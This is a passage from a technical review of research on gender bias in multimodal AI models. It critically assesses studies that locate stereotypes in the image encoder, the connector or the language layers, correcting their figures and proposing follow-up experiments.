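Kavuri and colleagues retrain one side of the model at a time, which avoids the problem of unequal inputs. Their test uses workplace photographs from a collection called VisoGender.

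*VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) contains 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations. In 230 of them, one person appears with an object, and the model must choose between captions such as "the doctor and her stethoscope" and "the doctor and his stethoscope". The other 460 show two people, for example a doctor and a patient. If their genders differ, the model must also identify which one is the doctor. The photographs show equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

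Resolution accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model chooses the right pronoun. Hall and colleagues measure bias as the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women. Kavuri and colleagues ignore the sign and call the result the gender gap:

$$\mathrm{GG}=\lvert RA_m-RA_f\rvert$$

If a model chooses correctly for 90% of the men and 70% of the women, the gender gap is 0.20.

A model can have a gap of zero and still show occupational stereotypes. For example, it might recognise every male engineer but only 60% of female ones, and every female nurse but only 60% of male ones. Its average accuracy across the two jobs would be 80% for both genders, so the gap would be zero. To detect such stereotypes, Hall and colleagues compared the gap in each occupation with US employment figures. They found no pattern for CLIP, but BLIP-2 was better at recognising men in jobs with fewer women.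 BLIP-2's overall gap on photographs of two people was 0.07, compared with 0.27 for CLIP.

The gender gap used by Kavuri and colleagues therefore mainly measures whether a model favours one pronoun in general. It is a poor measure of whether the model links women with nursing.

### Retraining one side at a time

PaliGemma2 is an LMM from Google that connects a SigLIP image encoder to the language model Gemma 2. Kavuri and colleagues call this language model the text encoder, but it also processes the visual tokens. The table shows the results of their main method, which trains the model on examples that contradict gender stereotypes. Each cell gives the mean accuracy, with the gender gap in brackets.

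| Retrained part | CLIP, one person | PaliGemma2, one person | PaliGemma2, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 (0.06) | 0.63 (0.33) | 0.68 (0.45) |
| Text side | 0.94 (0.05) | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Image side | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.40 (0.03) | 0.56 (0.18) |
| Both | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.10) |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more biased on the image encoder side and PaliGemma2 on the language side. The table shows that retraining those sides worked better, but that could have several explanations.

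For CLIP, the difference on photographs of one person is very small. VisoGender has 115 such photographs per gender, so a gap of 0.06 is about seven photographs. Hall and colleagues measured a gap of 0.14 on the same task with the same size of CLIP. These two measurements of the unmodified model differ by more than the gap that retraining removed. The cause could be different captions, or missing photographs, since VisoGender consists of links to pictures on the web. The results for photographs of two people are better evidence, because retraining the image encoder removed most of a much larger gap there.

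For PaliGemma2, retraining the image side reduced the one-person gap from 0.33 to 0.03, but accuracy also fell from 0.63 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The gap shrank because the retrained model was wrong about most men and most women. This result can't show how much bias the image encoder contributed, because the retraining damaged the model.

The success on the language side also has a simpler explanation than the removal of a stereotype. The original PaliGemma2 was right for 79% of the women but only 46% of the men, even though each photograph showed one person whose gender annotators could recognise. Most LMMs do far better on this task. PaliGemma2 may have favoured the female answer in general or handled this form of question poorly. Training its language model on similar examples would correct either problem, and accuracy rose to 99%.

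The training examples were celebrity portraits, unrelated to occupations. Kavuri and colleagues classified them as stereotypical or not based on fringes, smiles, beards, glasses and apparent age. One example that contradicts the stereotype shows a girl with neither a smile nor a fringe. Such portraits might well help a model recognise gender, but they provide no direct evidence against a link between women and nursing.

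Kavuri and colleagues suggest that retraining PaliGemma2's language side had more effect because that side is larger, with about 2.5 billion parameters compared with 0.5 billion on the image side. If so, the result reflects how much each side can change rather than how biased it was. The researchers also trained the image-side projection, which sits between the two sides, together with the image encoder, so the image-side results for PaliGemma2 include changes to the connector.

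### Other methods and conflicting figures

Kavuri and colleagues state that both rankings are consistent across methods, but their results for CLIP contradict this. When they subtracted a learned change from the weights, the ranking reversed on photographs of two people. The gap was larger after they changed the image encoder (0.33) than after they changed the text encoder. But accuracy fell sharply in both cases, so this method supports neither ranking.

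A third method, DAUDoS, trains on only about a third of the examples. It scores each example by how closely it resembles those that contradict stereotypes, then selects the highest-scoring ones. The paper describes the selected examples both as the most stereotypical and as the least, so it is unclear which kind the model was trained on. In CLIP, retraining the image encoder this way barely changed the two-person gap, from 0.30 to 0.29, and retraining the text encoder increased it to 0.37. In PaliGemma2, the method worked better on the language side, where the gap was 0.23, compared with 0.30 on the image side.

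Some of the published numbers also disagree with each other. For PaliGemma2 and photographs of two people, the paper's table and its bar chart give these gaps after training on examples that contradict stereotypes:

| Retrained part | Gap in the table | Gap in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Text side | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Image side | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The language side has the larger estimated effect in both versions, but the estimate for the image side differs greatly between them. A fall from 0.45 to 0.18 would be a substantial improvement, while a fall to 0.39 would be a small one.

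The row for the original CLIP on photographs of two people also contains an error. It lists accuracies of 0.41 for men and 0.65 for women, which give a mean of 0.53 and a gap of 0.24, not the stated 0.56 and 0.30. An accuracy of 0.71 for women would fit both stated values, so 0.65 is probably a misprint. The stated gap of 0.30 is also close to the 0.27 that Hall and colleagues measured.

### Images and descriptions in newer models

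Recent work on LMMs has not settled which side contributes more. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, attribute gender bias in LMMs to stereotypes that the language model learned from text. To counter this, they change the attention so that the text draws more on the visual tokens. To compare the two sides, they gave LLaVA 5,000 FACET photographs, with equal numbers of men and women, and restricted the model's attention in different ways.

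When text tokens could attend to visual tokens, LLaVA mentioned a gender in 95.8% of its answers, describing 2,305 people as male and 2,486 as female. When attention was allowed only between text tokens or only between visual tokens, it mentioned a gender in less than 10% of its answers, so these restrictions mostly stopped it from doing the task. It described 154 people as male and 90 as female with attention only between text tokens, and 208 as male and 258 as female with attention only between visual tokens. These counts are therefore weak evidence that the text biases answers towards men and the image biases them towards women.

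Zhao and colleagues also applied Weng and colleagues' repair to LLaVA, and the model's score on FACET fell from 0.927 to 0.737. This score measures whether the model names the gender that annotators saw. The repair deliberately blurs gender, so it should lower the score if it works, and the drop is little evidence about stereotypes.

Another approach is to convey the same information about a person in words and in a picture. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models wrote stories for a user whose gender was indicated in the input. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, received sentences such as "Hi! I'm a woman." and had a gender bias score of 21.43. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its multimodal counterpart, received a picture and scored 27.32. The paper suggests that pictures may trigger associations more effectively because they convey gender less explicitly,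 or that multimodal training may have added bias. Since both the model and the input changed, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

*Edu-MMBias* (2026), which tests models in educational settings, found a similar pattern. GPT-4o showed negligible bias when it received written descriptions of people, but its bias rose sharply with images, especially for race, socioeconomic status and health. The paper attributes this to images bypassing safeguards that developers trained on text. If that is right, the stereotypes could be in the language backbone, and images would fail to activate the training that normally suppresses them. A stronger effect from images would then not be evidence that the image encoder is biased.

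For disability, bias seems to come more from the text than the image. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt mentions a disability, models tend to add speculation and emotional language that the picture doesn't support. The paper attributes this to the language side rather than to errors in processing the image, but presents this explanation as an initial finding. As a more direct test, it proposes that future work vary the prompt's tone while keeping the picture the same.

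## Does the connector add, pass on or remove biased associations?

A connector can, in principle, add, pass on or remove biased associations. It cannot recover information about a person that the image encoder missed, but it can change how strongly the person's gender affects the language model. Studies show that connectors rearrange image vectors considerably while preserving most information about objects. No published study seems to have measured a demographic association before and after a connector, or to have corrected only the connector, so how much connectors contribute to biased answers is unknown.

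### What a connector can change

LLaVA's projector receives only the image encoder's output, so it can't pass on the information that a doctor in an image is a woman if the encoder's vectors don't contain it.

A connector can learn associations during training because they are general rules rather than facts about one person. In the first stage of LLaVA's training, only the connector changes. If the captions often call women in scrubs nurses, training can improve the model's predictions of those captions only by changing the connector.

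The design of the connector limits which rules it can learn. Let *z* be a patch vector and *g* the change in that vector if the person is a woman instead of a man. For a connector that consists of a single matrix *W*:

$$W(z+g)=Wz+Wg$$

The term *Wg* is the same whether the person wears scrubs or a suit. If training turns *Wg* towards a direction that the language model links with nursing, the representations of all women move towards "nurse" by the same amount. The two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5 could limit this shift to women in scrubs.

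Both of these connectors process each patch separately, so they can combine information about a face and scrubs only if the encoder has already put both into one patch vector. A Q-Former draws on all the patches at once, so it can combine this information itself. Because it starts from BERT's weights, it might also bring in associations that BERT learned from text.

### Stronger association, same readability

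A simplified example shows how a connector can strengthen an association without making gender any easier to read. Suppose that image vectors have only two coordinates, one for gender and one for occupation. A woman's photograph has the vector (0.2, 1) and a man's has (−0.2, 1). The language model becomes more likely to answer "nurse" the closer a vector is to the direction (1, 1). The woman's cosine similarity to that direction is:

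$$\frac{0.2\cdot 1+1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{0.2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\approx 0.83$$

The table shows what happens if the projector multiplies or divides the gender coordinate by five.

| | Woman | Man | Woman's similarity to "nurse" | Man's similarity to "nurse" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | (0.2, 1) | (−0.2, 1) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gender multiplied by five | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
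| Gender divided by five | (0.04, 1) | (−0.04, 1) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

A probe can identify the woman equally well in every row, because her gender coordinate is always positive and the man's is always negative. Random variation between photographs doesn't change this. If women's coordinates have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of them fall below zero. Multiplying the coordinates by five raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5, so the same 2% fall below zero. A gender probe therefore can't show whether a connector strengthens or weakens the association.

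The "nurse" direction in this example differs from the language model's input vector for the word "nurse". *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared visual tokens from three LLaVA-style models with the vectors of ordinary words and found that the two were nearly at right angles. The language model evidently responds to visual tokens even though they don't resemble words at the input. Researchers can measure the association in CLIP by comparing an image's vector with a word's vector, but they therefore can't do the same with the connector's output.

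Enlarging a coordinate also has little effect if the language model doesn't use it. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) removed directions from the connector output of several models, including Qwen2-Audio, which processes speech. Five directions in which text vectors hardly vary contained 97.6% of the variation in Qwen2-Audio's connector output, yet removing them slightly improved the language model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.1%. Removing five directions in which text vectors do vary, which contained only 1.8% of the variation, raised the loss by 1.0%. A small gender coordinate could similarly matter more than a much larger one that the language model can't use.

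### Connectors that receive the question

InstructBLIP's Q-Former also receives the user's instruction, so a question about the doctor's job may lead it to pass on information about the scrubs and stethoscope. It may also pass on gender if gender helped predict the answers in its training data.

This connector can also add information about the person that isn't in the image. In the question "Is she the nurse?", the word "she" identifies the person as a woman even if the photograph shows her from behind. Results from activation replacement fit the idea that the connector selects information according to the prompt. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that InstructBLIP's image layers contribute almost nothing to gender bias when the prompt names an occupation but dominate when it doesn't, while LLaVA-1.5's contribute about 30% with occupation prompts.

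### Evidence from both sides of the connector

Probes confirm that ordinary visual content reaches the language model. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) tested the projector output of 13 models from the LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen-VL and InternVL families. They paired each of 1,000 questions with an unrelated picture, averaged the picture's visual tokens, and trained a linear probe to identify which of 20 object and scene classes it belonged to. The probes were 74.4 to 78.5% accurate, compared with 5% by chance.

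Wang and colleagues conclude that the projector faithfully encodes the image. But they did not run a matching probe on the encoder's output, so their result can't show whether the projector lost anything. The categories they tested were objects and scenes, not gender, race or age.

Billa did probe both sides, using the same kind of classifier on averaged vectors:

| Model | What the probe identified | Accuracy before connector | Accuracy after connector |
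|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Object, 69 categories | 78.4% | 77.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Object, 12 broad categories | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speaker, 91 people | 88.0% | 81.6% |
| Ultravox | Speaker, 91 people | 50.8% | 19.6% |
| Ultravox | Speaker's emotion, six categories | 67.9% | 62.1% |

LLaVA's connector hardly affected information about object categories. The connector in Ultravox, a speech model, made speakers much harder to identify, so connectors can remove personal information, or at least make it less accessible. Speaker identity is the closest of these attributes to a demographic one, but the result is little evidence about gender, because a probe may confuse two women's voices and still distinguish women from men.

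Lower probe accuracy after a connector doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), which follows visual information through the encoder, projector and language model, points out that later layers can make information linearly readable even if it was not linearly readable in the visual tokens. A linear probe at the connector would miss that information.

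Connectors can also preserve information while changing which pictures the model represents as similar. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many of each picture's nearest neighbours were the same before and after the connector. They also searched a collection of bird photographs for pictures of the same species, counting a search as successful if any of the first five results was correct.

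| Model | Share of 100 nearest neighbours kept | Successful searches before connector | Successful searches after connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

In LLaVA and Idefics2, the connector made the searches less successful. In Qwen2.5-VL, it replaced nearly all the neighbours and more than doubled the success rate. Li and colleagues suspect that the models differ because Qwen's developers continued to train the image encoder along with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. When they are trained together, the connector can do part of the encoding, so the encoder's output alone may be a poor guide to what the language model receives.

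Embedding association tests for bias depend on which pictures lie close together. If a connector replaces more than half of a picture's neighbours, an association score for CLIP may not apply to LLaVA's visual tokens. The association could become stronger, weaker or different, and the results from bird photographs can't show which.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. The average error on COCO was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 patches and widens each vector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, while Idefics2 compresses 576 patches into 64 tokens. LLaVA's low error suggests that its connector preserves most of the information from the encoder, presumably including gender. The higher errors are harder to interpret because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the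 reconstruction network may have failed to learn a mapping that exists.

All the demographic evidence comes from measurements taken after the connector. The gender probe by Marin-Llobet and colleagues was 97% accurate on visual tokens at the language model's fourth layer, so information about gender passes through the connector. They also conclude that the gender associations originate in the vision encoder, because female associations weaken in the late layers when the model is given a picture but strengthen when it is given only an occupation's name. This contrast shows that the model processes pictures and text differently. But the visual tokens had already passed through the connector and several language-model layers, so it doesn't establish whether the encoder or the connector produced the associations.

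### Training and repairing the connector

*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repairing the connector (a projector). The researchers trained a model to write chest X-ray reports and tried to make the reports similarly accurate for patients of different ages, races and genders. They first trained the projector alone, without any fairness measure. They then trained it together with small adapters in the language model and penalized both for carrying demographic information.

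The penalty relies on a classifier φ that guesses a patient's attribute *a* from the language model's internal vector *h*. It compares the classifier's success on the patient's own image *x* with its success on another patient's image *x′*:

$$I=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\phi(a\mid h(x))\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\phi(a\mid h(x'))\right]$$

Suppose the classifier always gives the correct sex a probability of 90%, and half of the patients are women. The first average is ln 0.9, or −0.11. In the second, the other patient has the same sex half the time, so it is the average of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1, or −1.20. The penalty is then 1.10. If the vectors contain no information about sex, the classifier can only give each sex a probability of 50%, and the penalty is zero.

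The method reduced some gaps. Bhosale and colleagues compared age groups within the same race and gender and found a gap of 7.33 points in a score for clinical correctness, compared with 10.38 for LLaVA-Rad, an existing radiology model. The gender gap was 1.08 points, compared with 1.17 for LLaVA-Rad. Since the penalty changed the projector and the language model's adapters together, these results don't show what changing the projector alone would achieve. They also measure differences in accuracy between patient groups, not stereotypes.

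The experiment by Kavuri and colleagues has a similar limitation, because they retrained PaliGemma2's connector together with its image encoder. A third approach leaves the weights unchanged. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (2024) adjusts internal vectors while the model runs. One version finds the direction of the adjustment with a single optimization step on the visual input. The method reduced how often LLaVA and Llama 3 models mentioned attributes such as race and age, but this doesn't show whether the connector had strengthened those attributes.

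Changing only the connector may not be enough to remove a biased association if the language model has learned to use the connector's output in a particular way. Billa trained adapters in Ultravox's language model to recognize emotions, leaving the encoder and connector unchanged. Accuracy rose from 17.3% to 61.8%, so the connector had already been passing on information that the language model didn't use. Billa also cites preliminary evidence that training only the connector of an audio model made it rely more on text when text and sound conflicted. Training a connector to pass on less gender information could similarly make the language model rely more on stereotypes it learned from text.

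### The missing experiment

An experiment on LLaVA-1.5 could measure the connector's contribution directly:

1. Collect photographs of male and female doctors in similar settings, and photographs of nurses with equal numbers of men and women. Record the average patch vector for each photograph before and after the connector.
2. Train a gender probe on each side.
3. On each side, measure how much closer the female doctors are to the nurses than the male doctors are.
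4. Multiply the gender component of the connector's output by several factors, such as 0, 0.5, 2 and 5, and record how the probability of "nurse" changes.
5. Train several new connectors with the encoder and language model frozen, half of them on the original data and half on data in which gender and occupation are unrelated. Compare the gaps in the models' answers.

The association test in step 3 uses only pictures, so it doesn't require visual tokens to resemble word vectors. The nurse pictures must be balanced by gender because female doctors would otherwise be closer to them simply for being women. The researchers should report the raw difference in similarity as well as the effect size *d*, because *d* can stay almost unchanged when the connector stretches the gender coordinate.

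Researchers should also take the vectors directly from the connector, before the first language-model layer. Wang and colleagues found that the language model's weights pull visual and text tokens towards shared directions. Several standard measures of the tokens' similarity stayed high even when random noise replaced the visual tokens, which lowered accuracy by 38 to 50 percentage points.

If the probe is equally accurate on both sides of the connector but the difference in step 3 grows, the connector strengthens the association. Step 4 would show whether the language model responds to that change. Step 5 tests whether the connector's training data causes part of the bias. Training several connectors on each kind of data would show how much the gap varies by chance. This would take modest compute, since LLaVA's connector has about 21 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion in its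 language model.

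## Which layers of the language model shape the biased answer?

Information about gender in the middle layers of a multimodal model's language backbone affects its answers, but researchers have not yet shown which layers link "woman" to "nurse". The broadest comparison of layers changed a word in the question, not the person in the picture. This change should not be able to affect the image encoder, but the study reports an effect there. Another study found that visual tokens lose their associations with women in the late layers while the models answer "male". This loss may not cause the answer, and it doesn't show that the associations came from the image encoder.

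### Swapping a word in the question

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* applies causal mediation analysis to eight LMMs, including LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. The researchers showed each model photographs from FACET and COCO and asked questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" They asked each question once with the person's actual gender and once with the opposite gender. For each layer, the procedure was as follows:

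1. Run the model with the actual gender in the question and save the layer's activations, *A*₀.
2. Run it with the opposite gender and save the activations, *A*₁.
3. Run it with the opposite gender again, but replace the layer's activations with a mixture of the two.
4. Measure how far the score for "yes" moves back towards its value in the first run.

The mixture is:

$$A=\alpha A_0+(1-\alpha)A_1$$

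The researchers usually set α to 0.4, so 40% of the mixture came from the question with the actual gender. They calculated a layer's share by dividing the change caused by the mixture (the indirect effect) by the change caused by swapping the word (the total effect). For example, if swapping the word lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.40 and the mixture raises it to 0.50, the layer's share is 50%.

The shares for FACET, with 500 photographs per model, were:

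| Model | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Image layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | about 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 5% | 25% | 37% | about 0% |

The paper concludes that the output is most sensitive to the language layers, and that in LLaVA-1.5 this sensitivity grows with depth. On COCO, however, the share in LLaVA-1.5-7B rose only from 24% to 28%.

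With a 40% mixture, the share measures how the model handles a blend of "male" and "female" introduced at a certain depth, so its rise with depth doesn't show that later layers add more bias. If the researchers had replaced a language layer's activations completely, every layer would have had a share of 100%, because all later layers depend on those activations.

A more informative experiment would replace the activations only at the last position in the sequence, where the model produces its answer. The first layer where this replacement changed the answer would show by which layer information from the gender word reaches that position.

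The shares also vary between the paper's tests. The share for language layer 0 of LLaVA-1.5-7B is 33% in the main results, 65% in a test of how many layers to sample, and 0% in a test with 100 photographs and a 20% mixture. The units are also uncertain. The paper describes its main effects as differences between logits, but the total effect of about −0.115 for this model matches the value for probabilities in another of its tables, which gives −0.89 for logits.

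### Recognizing gender is not a bias

The total effect in this experiment mostly measures whether a model recognizes gender. If the photograph shows a female nurse, an accurate model answers "yes" to a question about a female nurse and "no" to one about a male nurse, which produces the largest possible effect. A model that can't recognize the person's gender might give the same answer to both, which produces no effect.

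To measure a stereotype, the researchers would have to compare occupations or ask a question that doesn't mention gender. For example, they could ask "Is this person a nurse?" about similar photographs of male and female doctors, then trace the difference between the two groups through the layers.

The same problem affects what the paper calls implicit associations. When the question named the wrong gender, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.10. This rose to 0.44 after the researchers mixed in activations from the question that named the right gender. The paper interprets the rise as a hidden bias, but an unbiased model's probability should rise too, because the added activations come from a question whose correct answer is "yes".

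The researchers also estimated indirect effects without intervening, by comparing the activations across all the photographs, and found values close to zero. They conclude that the model can represent gender without using it. A simpler explanation is that the sample had equal numbers of men and women, so "male" and "female" appeared equally often in the questions with the right gender and in those with the wrong one. The overall distribution of activations can therefore stay the same even if swapping the word changes the activations for every photograph.

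### An effect where there should be none

The share of about 34% for LLaVA's image layers conflicts with how the model works. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the image encoder receives only the picture and the text joins the visual tokens after the connector. Changing "female" to "male" in the question therefore can't affect the image encoder.

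*A*₀ and *A*₁ are therefore identical in every image layer, and mixing them gives the same activations for any value of α. Replacing the activations with the mixture should leave the answer unchanged, so the expected share for the image layers is zero.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* does not explain why it found a share of 34%. The paper's more detailed measurements suggest an error that affects all layers. On FACET, the indirect effect was between −0.030 and −0.040 in every image layer tested and −0.040 in the first language layer. On COCO, it was −0.085 in all of these layers. A real effect of gender would be unlikely to stay so constant from the first image layer to the last. In a different test, which used summarized activations, the effect for the image layers was zero.

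One possible cause is a small difference between running the model with and without the intervention code. If this error added the same amount to every layer, subtracting it would considerably reduce the language layers' shares. They would rise from about 0% to 31% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, instead of from 33% to 65%, and from about 4% to 33% in the 13B version. This correction is speculative, but the 34% can't be read as the image encoder's contribution to gender bias. The same is true of the higher share of about 44% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which the paper links to that model's architecture.

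InstructBLIP's near-zero result is expected from its design, because its Q-Former receives the question but its image encoder does not. The result therefore does not measure how biased the image encoder is, or whether the Q-Former selects information according to the question.

It is also doubtful that InstructBLIP's image layers matter most when the question leaves out the occupation. They have the largest effect in only two of the four sets of such questions, which mention attributes such as skin tone or hair instead, and they exceed the largest language effect by only 0.005 in one set and 0.011 in the other. In one of these sets, the effect attributed to an image layer is −0.274, more than six times the total effect of −0.042. The image encoder doesn't receive these questions either, so a measurement error is more plausible than a change in the source of the bias.

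### Measuring associations in visual tokens

Marin-Llobet and colleagues examined the visual tokens directly as they passed through the language model. Their measure, the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), builds on LatentLens, a method that describes visual tokens by finding words with similar vectors.

To build LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through a language model and stored the vectors of the words at eight layers. A word's vector depends on its context, so "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower has a different vector from "clocks" in a caption about a shop. The method then finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a visual token. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words described the picture. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, at least one word did for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24%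 for the logit lens.

LALS compares visual tokens with gendered words instead, such as "mother" and "father". For each visual token *t* at layer *ℓ*, it finds the 20 nearest words. Each word *i* has a value *g* of +1 if it is female and −1 if it is male, and the score is the average:

$$\mathrm{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(t,\ell)}g_i$$

Here *k* is 20 and *N* is the set of nearest words. If 14 of the words are female and six are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over *T*, the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction:

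$$\mathrm{LALS}_{\text{image}}(\ell)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathrm{LALS}(t,\ell)$$

A few patches can therefore determine the result for a picture, for example those that show scrubs or flowers.

Several checks suggest that LALS responds to gender. Randomly reassigning the labels "male" and "female" to the words reduced the signal by 98%. Ten pictures without people had an average score of +0.001. Adding a man or a woman to the same kitchen or construction site shifted the score in the expected direction, mostly in the patches around that person.

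### Female associations that fade

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the pictures of faceless workers for the main experiment, and a human annotator removed any that revealed the worker's gender. The models tested were Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and a version of LLaVA-NeXT.

When asked to describe what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned a gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and described 80% of delivery drivers as male. When asked to guess whether the person was male or female, the four models chose "male" for 100% of the firefighters, 88 to 97% of the hairdressers and 82 to 88% of the florists, but only 33 to 58% of the nurses.

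The question always offered "male" before "female", and Marin-Llobet and colleagues report no test with the order reversed. Part of the preference for "male" could therefore come from the order of the options.

The researchers found three patterns in the visual tokens:

| Example occupations | Association in the visual tokens | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, construction worker | Male in all layers, often strongest in the late ones | Male |
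| Nurse, makeup artist | Female, peaks in the middle or later, then weakens | Female |
| Florist, hairdresser | Female in the middle layers, then falls sharply and sometimes becomes male | Male |

No occupation with a male association in the middle layers got mostly female answers. The patterns were similar in all four models, although in LLaVA the female associations only faded towards zero. A small test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar curves. Their correlation with the curves from the generated pictures was 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, but the correlation for nurses was not statistically significant.

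Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female associations and let male ones through. The curves alone don't establish this, because male associations would also look stronger and female ones weaker if the late layers moved all visual tokens slightly closer to male words. A curve for pictures without people would help test this alternative by showing whether their scores also become more male in the late layers, but the researchers report only a single average for those pictures.

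Changes in the format of the vectors could also affect the curves. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in the earliest layers most closely resemble text vectors from around layers 8 to 16. The similarity between a visual token and a gendered word can therefore change with depth for reasons unrelated to gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they did not test how much their curves depend on the LatentLens projection, which they consider least reliable in early layers.

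### Does the fading change the answer?

The model generates its answer at the last position in the sequence, which can draw on the visual tokens in any layer. If the middle layers have already copied information about the person to that position, changing the visual tokens in later layers may not affect the answer. Two interventions by Marin-Llobet and colleagues support this possibility.

In the first intervention, the researchers removed gender information from the visual tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. They subtracted the average vector of the male words from that of the female words and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a gender direction *d*. They then removed the part of each visual token *h* that lies along *d*:

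$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

This weakened the female association by roughly 60 to 90% for nurses, preschool teachers, librarians and florists. The share labelled female fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. All the firefighters were still labelled male. There were only 20 pictures per occupation, so the number labelled female fell from 13 to six for nurses and by just two for librarians.

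The other intervention added gender information. The researchers calculated the average difference between the visual tokens of visibly female and visibly male people, then added it to the visual tokens of pictures from three occupations whose workers the models mostly labelled male. Doing this in the middle layers of Qwen2-VL raised the share of female answers from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA, the share rose to about 97%. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so damage to the activations alone does not explain the change.

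These results show that the models use gender information from the visual tokens in the middle layers. They are weaker evidence about stereotypes, because adding the average difference between women and men is much like drawing a woman into the picture. A model could respond correctly to this change without associating florists with women.

Adding the same vector in the late layers did not change the answers. If visual tokens in those layers have little influence, the fading of their female associations is unlikely to be why the model answers "male". The comparison is not quite fair, because activations in late layers are several times larger, so the same vector changes them proportionally less. Still, the last position in the sequence is the place to look for the change from "female" to "male". Researchers could measure gender there at every layer, then replace the activations at that position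 to test which layers matter.

### Do the associations originate in the image encoder?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues trace the associations to the image encoder mainly because female associations fade in the language model's late layers when the model is given pictures, but strengthen when it is given only occupation names. However, the fading happens after the image encoder has run, so it can't show where the associations came from.

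The difference between pictures and text may come from training. Krojer and colleagues explain that captioning models learn by predicting the words of the caption, not the visual tokens. After the word "nurse", the late layers help predict the next word, which may well be a female one such as "she". At the position of a visual token, there is no next word to predict. Associations could therefore strengthen in text and fade in visual tokens even if the language model produced both.

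The strengthening in the text-only test also shows that the backbone has its own association between these occupations and women. The image encoder could still have a similar association, but this result makes the backbone harder to exclude as a source.

Another test changed only the colour of the clothing in each picture. A pink hat reduced the male association of construction workers by about half compared with a blue one, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female association of nurses compared with blue scrubs. The colour therefore influenced the visual tokens.

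The encoder must have passed on the colour for this to happen, but it need not have linked pink with women. The language model may have learned that link from text and applied it when it received the colour. Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured associations for occupation names without a picture, but not for phrases such as "pink scrubs" and "blue scrubs". If these phrases produced the same difference, the language model could explain the result.

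The base Qwen2-VL model, which had not been through the final training stage of instruction tuning, showed the same patterns as the instruction-tuned version, though the late fading was milder. Instruction tuning therefore strengthened the fading but didn't create it. But the base model had already learned from both images and text, so comparing the two models doesn't separate the encoder's effect from the backbone's.

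Some occupations have a female association from the earliest language layers, when the language model has done little processing that could add one. This is the best evidence that the association comes from the encoder, although the connector could also have produced it. In a preliminary test, the researchers compared the visual vectors of faceless workers with those of people whose gender was clear. About 70 to 80% of the nearest neighbours of florists and preschool teachers were women, compared with almost none for construction workers. But the women in the comparison pictures were indoors and the men outdoors, so the vectors may have matched because of the setting.

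All these results could come from an image encoder that links florists with women or from a language model that infers the link from flowers and aprons. Measuring the association in the encoder's output, before the connector, could distinguish between these explanations.

### Fairness in the last ten layers

Late layers can also change a model's stated opinions about gender. In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) asked LMMs questions such as which gender is more likely to do a better job as a computer scientist. The possible answers included "Male", "Female", "Both" and "Equal". The instructions described any picture as a reference, not as strong evidence.

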